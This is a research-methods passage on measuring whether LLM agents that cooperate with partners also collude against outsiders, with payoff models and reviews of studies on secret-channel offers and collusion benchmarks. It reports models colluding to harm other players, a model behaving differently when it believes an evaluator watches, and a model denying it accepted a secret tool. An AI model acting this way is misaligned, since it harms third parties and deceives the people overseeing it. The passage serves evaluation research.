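The same weights also imply a price in the drinks market, where selfish sellers charge 1.47. If each seller gives its rival's profit a weight of *a* and the buyers' surplus a weight of *b*, the earlier price formula becomes

$$p=1+\frac{0.25\,(1-b)}{1-(1+a)\,q}$$

where *q* is again the share of potential buyers that each seller attracts.

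| *a* | *b* | Reply to a cooperator at *L* = 0 | Cooperates with a cooperator when | Price if both sellers are like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Cooperates | *L* is below 0.78 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Cooperates | *L* is below 1.4 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Cooperates | *L* is below 7 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Cooperates | Always | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Defects | *L* is above 5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.9 | Defects | The outsider gains more than 2.2 | 1.05 |
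| 0 | 0 | Defects | Never | 1.47 |

The four agents with *a* = 0.9 all score 100% in the ordinary dilemma, but their prices range from 1.31 to 1.89. These agents would need a *b* of about 0.8 to charge buyers no more than selfish sellers would. The agent that cares only about outsiders scores 0% and charges the lowest price. The agent with a negative *b* prefers outcomes that harm the outsider, so it starts cooperating once the harm is large enough.

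A single stopping point doesn't determine both weights. An agent that stops at *L* = 1 could have *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, or *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1. Researchers can measure *a* separately by removing the outsider and raising the temptation payoff *T* from 5 until the agent defects. The agent cooperates as long as 3 + 3*a* exceeds *T*, so one with *a* = 1 cooperates until *T* reaches 6, and one with *a* = 0.7 until *T* reaches 5.1.

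Cooperating with a defector takes 1 point from the agent and gives the partner 4, so the condition for cooperating is 4*a* − 1 > *bL*. With fixed weights, anyone who would help a cooperator should then be even more willing to help a defector. But Claude Opus 4.6 and most people are more willing to help a cooperator, so researchers need separate estimates of *a* for partners who cooperated and partners who defected.

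The rule that determines the outsider's loss also matters. In one version of the Bonn experiment, a single cooperator caused the whole loss. An agent responding to a cooperator in that version can't prevent the harm, so its response can't be used to measure *b*. If the players move at the same time, the agent's choice also depends on what it expects its partner to do, and expectations strongly influenced the players in Bonn. A test of *b* should show the agent its partner's move and make the outsider's loss depend on the agent's own move.

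### Telling weights from errors

Language models don't switch at an exact value of *L*. A common way to allow for this is to let the chance of cooperating rise smoothly with the advantage of doing so:

$$P(\text{cooperate})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(3a-2-bL)}}$$

The precision β describes how closely choices follow the weights. With *a* = 0.9 and β = 1, raising *L* from 0 to 3 lowers cooperation from 67% to 12% if *b* is 0.9, but only to 60% if *b* is 0.1. At β = 0, the agent cooperates half the time, however large the harm is. For any positive β, cooperation crosses 50% at the stopping point in the table, so that point is a better measure than the cooperation rate at any one level of harm.

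*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates weights and errors together in this way. Its model has weights on the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also allows for agents that look only one round ahead, repeat their last move, or sometimes choose at random. In one of the three games, paying into a common pool costs the contributor but raises the players' total earnings, and each contribution either helps or harms the environment. This nearly sweeps *L* from benefit to harm, with the environment as the outsider. The researchers told the agents how the partner would play, so mistaken expectations about the partner can't explain the choices.

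They ran 500 scenarios of each game with three open models, mostly instructed to hold particular values. They also gave the models 15 separate tests of preferences, such as dividing money with a stranger. Preferences estimated from those tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of the agent fitted to its play in one game helped predict its play in the others. Researchers should therefore measure *b* in a game. However, concern for an environmental score may not carry over to concern for a customer losing money, or the reverse.

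*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) suggests one reason why separate tests mislead. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when prompted to choose as a participant, but prosocial when prompted to predict what a participant would prefer. The order of the options also affected the scores.

### Design choices and what each rules out

Testing negative values of *L* shows whether an agent is avoiding harm or just avoiding games with outsiders. At *L* = −3, the outsider gains 3 points from each cooperative move, so an agent that cares about the outsider should cooperate more than in the ordinary dilemma. The sweep should also include a game at *L* = 0 that mentions the outsider. If cooperation is lower there than in the ordinary dilemma, mentioning the outsider reduces cooperation even when cooperating does the outsider no harm.

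If the outsider is passive, an agent's restraint can't come from fear of retaliation. Suppose instead that the outsider can take *F* points from each player who cooperates. An agent with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0 gives the outsider no weight, but it stops cooperating once *F* exceeds 0.7, so it looks considerate. Comparing an agent's play in the two versions shows how much of its restraint comes from fear of retaliation. Cartel customers usually can't retaliate, so the passive version is closer to their situation.

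Repeated play raises a similar problem with the partner, because an agent may cooperate now to gain later. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) recommend changing only what the agent could later gain from cooperating, for example by varying whether the partner will learn what the agent did. If the agent's behavior changes, future gain was part of the motive. They also suggest rewarding the partner with tasks it prefers instead of credits, since the agent has less to gain later from the partner's enjoyment than from the partner's wealth. A more basic difficulty they point out is that nobody knows whether models value the credits or points in an experiment. The weights *a* and *b* compare other parties' points with the agent's own, so they mean little if the agent is indifferent to its own points.

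The choice must therefore make the agent give up something it acts as if it wants. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. When they couldn't keep any points, the group names alone produced strong favoritism in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, with a median of about 6 points. When they could keep points, the median fell to about 2.

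But one-round tests can miss what agents learn from each other. When Chen's agents could keep points, ten earlier rounds of play raised favoritism by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models. The favoritism extended to strangers with the same group name. An invented history in which their own group favored the other side reversed the favoritism in all 15 models, so the agents were mostly copying what they had seen. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial after real play, splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it responded strongly to an invented history of polarized groups. Researchers should sweep *L* once with fresh agents and again after the agents have worked together.

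Whether the prompt should state the outsider's loss depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the prompt gives the loss as a number, an agent that carries on does so knowingly. If the agent has to work out the loss, for instance from sales figures, the test also measures whether the agent looks for harm. An agent that stops at *L* = 0.8 when told the loss, but never stops when it has to find it out, needs better information more than better values. The owners on FavorBench may have been such agents, since they did less harm after reading failure reports.

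Agents may also treat human and AI outsiders differently. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents into groups and had them divide points between two recipients, where any gain for one was a loss for the other. The agents favored their own group when the other group consisted of AI agents, but not when the prompt said it was human. The bias could persist when they were unsure whether the other side was human. A test with AI outsiders may therefore overstate an agent's bias against human customers. If the test announces that the outsiders are human, it may understate the bias the agent would show in a market where it sees only order numbers.

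The last choice is whether to offer a harmless way to help the partner, as psychologists did in their games between groups. Suppose a third move helps the partner just as much and leaves the outsider alone, but costs the agent *c* points more than the harmful move. The agent prefers it when

$$bL>c$$

The partner's gain is the same either way, so *a* doesn't affect the choice and the test measures *b* directly. At *L* = 0.5, the agent with *b* = 0.9 would give up at most 0.45 points to avoid the harm, while the agent with *b* = 0.1 would give up at most 0.05.

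### Offers of an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz offered one of four players a private channel to another player, or private strategic hints for the two of them. In the usual prompt, they described the tool as unfair to the others. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted. They also tested a neutral version of the offer, which kept the tool just as private but omitted the references to unfairness and to fighting other players.

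| Model | Unfair channel | Unfair hints | Neutral channel | Neutral hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
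| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models at the bottom of the table refused unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but they all accepted the same channel when the offer was neutral. The players accepted offers partly because they were instructed to maximise survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

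Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open models continue the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players lie about their cards and may challenge the previous player's claim. Allies with a private channel stopped challenging each other, and their overall challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other two players' score stayed at about 3.

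The other game, Cleanup, had almost the opposite result. Players collect apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river, and can briefly freeze a neighbour. After two players got the channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. The allies' average also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, though that change could be chance. All four players together earned about half as much as before.

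Zeng and Rudzicz compare these scores with those from games without tools and conclude that both games meet the payoff definition of collusion. The evidence is stronger for the allies' gain than for the victims' loss in Liar's Bar, and the reverse is true in Cleanup. The newer models that had turned down unfair offers were not the ones that did the harm.

The acceptance rates can't be converted into a value of *b* because the offers didn't include how many points anyone would gain or lose. They also measure something different from cooperation in a dilemma. An entirely selfish agent would accept a secret tool because it expects to benefit, but it would defect in a single-round dilemma because cooperating means giving up points.

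### Collusion in words and in actions

*Colosseum* studies teams with a shared goal, such as assigning software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. The researchers can calculate how well any combination of actions serves that goal, so they can measure how much worse the team does at it when two agents collude.

*Colosseum* calculates each agent's *regret*, the reward it missed by not choosing its best action given what everyone else did. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If the two colluders each missed 1 point and the others each missed 4, the advantage is 3. Two agents can gain an advantage by taking the tasks that suit them without lowering the team's total, so a positive advantage doesn't prove harm. *Colosseum* therefore reports the whole team's regret too, and uses a language model to rate the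 agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main test, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel, with no suggestion that they should use it against the team. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, counting any increase, however small. Averaged over all the models, it rose by 0.31, with an uncertainty range from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed what the agents did. It did reliably make their messages sound more collusive, raising the rating by 0.51, with a range from 0.35 to 0.71.

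In a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, coalition advantage did rise, by 2.18. The researchers had picked this model because it already stood out, which makes the result less convincing. The main test also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Some messages were ordinary teamwork, such as one agent telling another which task it would take so that they wouldn't both do it.

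Researchers who had only read the messages would have overestimated the harm. Failed attempts still matter, though, because more capable agents might succeed.

### Restraint that isn't concern

A model may avoid harming the outsider because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral private channel when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, and always refused it when the prompt did, even if the prompt said that the evaluator couldn't see its decision. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted unfair hints 68% of the time when there was no evaluator or the evaluator couldn't see its decision, and 36% of the time when the evaluator could see it.

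*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects a test. The paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave. Researchers can run the same payoffs with and without an evaluator, and present them as ordinary work instead of a table of points. They should also rely on logs rather than the model's own account. When Zeng and Rudzicz later asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether it had accepted a secret tool, the model denied it every time the questioner could see only its answer.

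The wording can also act as an instruction. When Zeng and Rudzicz added explicit ethical concerns to the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to zero. The model had already recognized the problem, since it mentioned the unfair advantage in 90% of its explanations for accepting unfair offers, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when refusing. A prompt meant to measure *b* should state the outsider's loss as a number and leave out words such as "unfair". A separate version can include them. If an agent stops at *L* = 7 without such words and at *L* = 1 with them, the *L* = 1 result is a poor guide to how it would act in a market where nobody uses them.

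Incompetent agents can look restrained because they fail to do harm. *Colosseum* told agents running on the open model Kimi K2 to collude, and even let them act first, but they gained little and missed better actions that were available. Agents can also look restrained because they lack power. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually reached their goals, while coalitions of ordinary departments often couldn't. A test should first check that the agents can coordinate on an equally difficult task that harms nobody. If they can't, their failure to coordinate on a harmful one isn't evidence of concern for outsiders.

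Refusal can be mistaken for concern for other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every unfair tool, but it also refused every tool that the prompt described as fair and available to all players. Qwen2.5-72B also refused every unfair tool but accepted every fair one. The two models would have had the same result on a test with only unfair tools.

The games in the sweep with *L* below zero would expose an agent that defects whenever an outsider appears. Researchers should count refusals to play separately from defections, because an agent that refuses has not chosen to defect.

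### What each view predicts

To compare the three views, researchers would measure *a* and *b* for many models, vary *L* in one-round and repeated games, and then have the same models sell drinks. The sellers' prompt would have to state what higher prices cost the buyers.

| View | High scorers as *L* rises | Weights across models | Prices in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and collusion are one behavior | Keep cooperating | *b* is near zero even when *a* is high | Rise with the cooperation score |
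| Prosocial agents spare outsiders | Stop near *L* = 1 | *a* and *b* are high together | Fall as the cooperation score rises |
| Collusion needs no cooperative disposition | Follow their instructions and incentives | Neither weight adds much to a forecast | Depend on the instructions and the market |

The first view is mainly about reciprocity, so the repeated game is its main test. If agents stopped reciprocating as *L* rose, they would be giving some weight to the outsider's interests after all.

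On the third view, an agent told to maximize its own points should defect in a one-round game and may cooperate in a repeated game, regardless of the level of harm. Changing the instruction or the length of the game should then affect behavior more than changing the model.

The weights might also be unrelated, with some high scorers stopping at 0.8 and others at 7. The cooperation score would then predict prices poorly even if dispositions strongly affected them, and a forecaster would do better to measure *b*.
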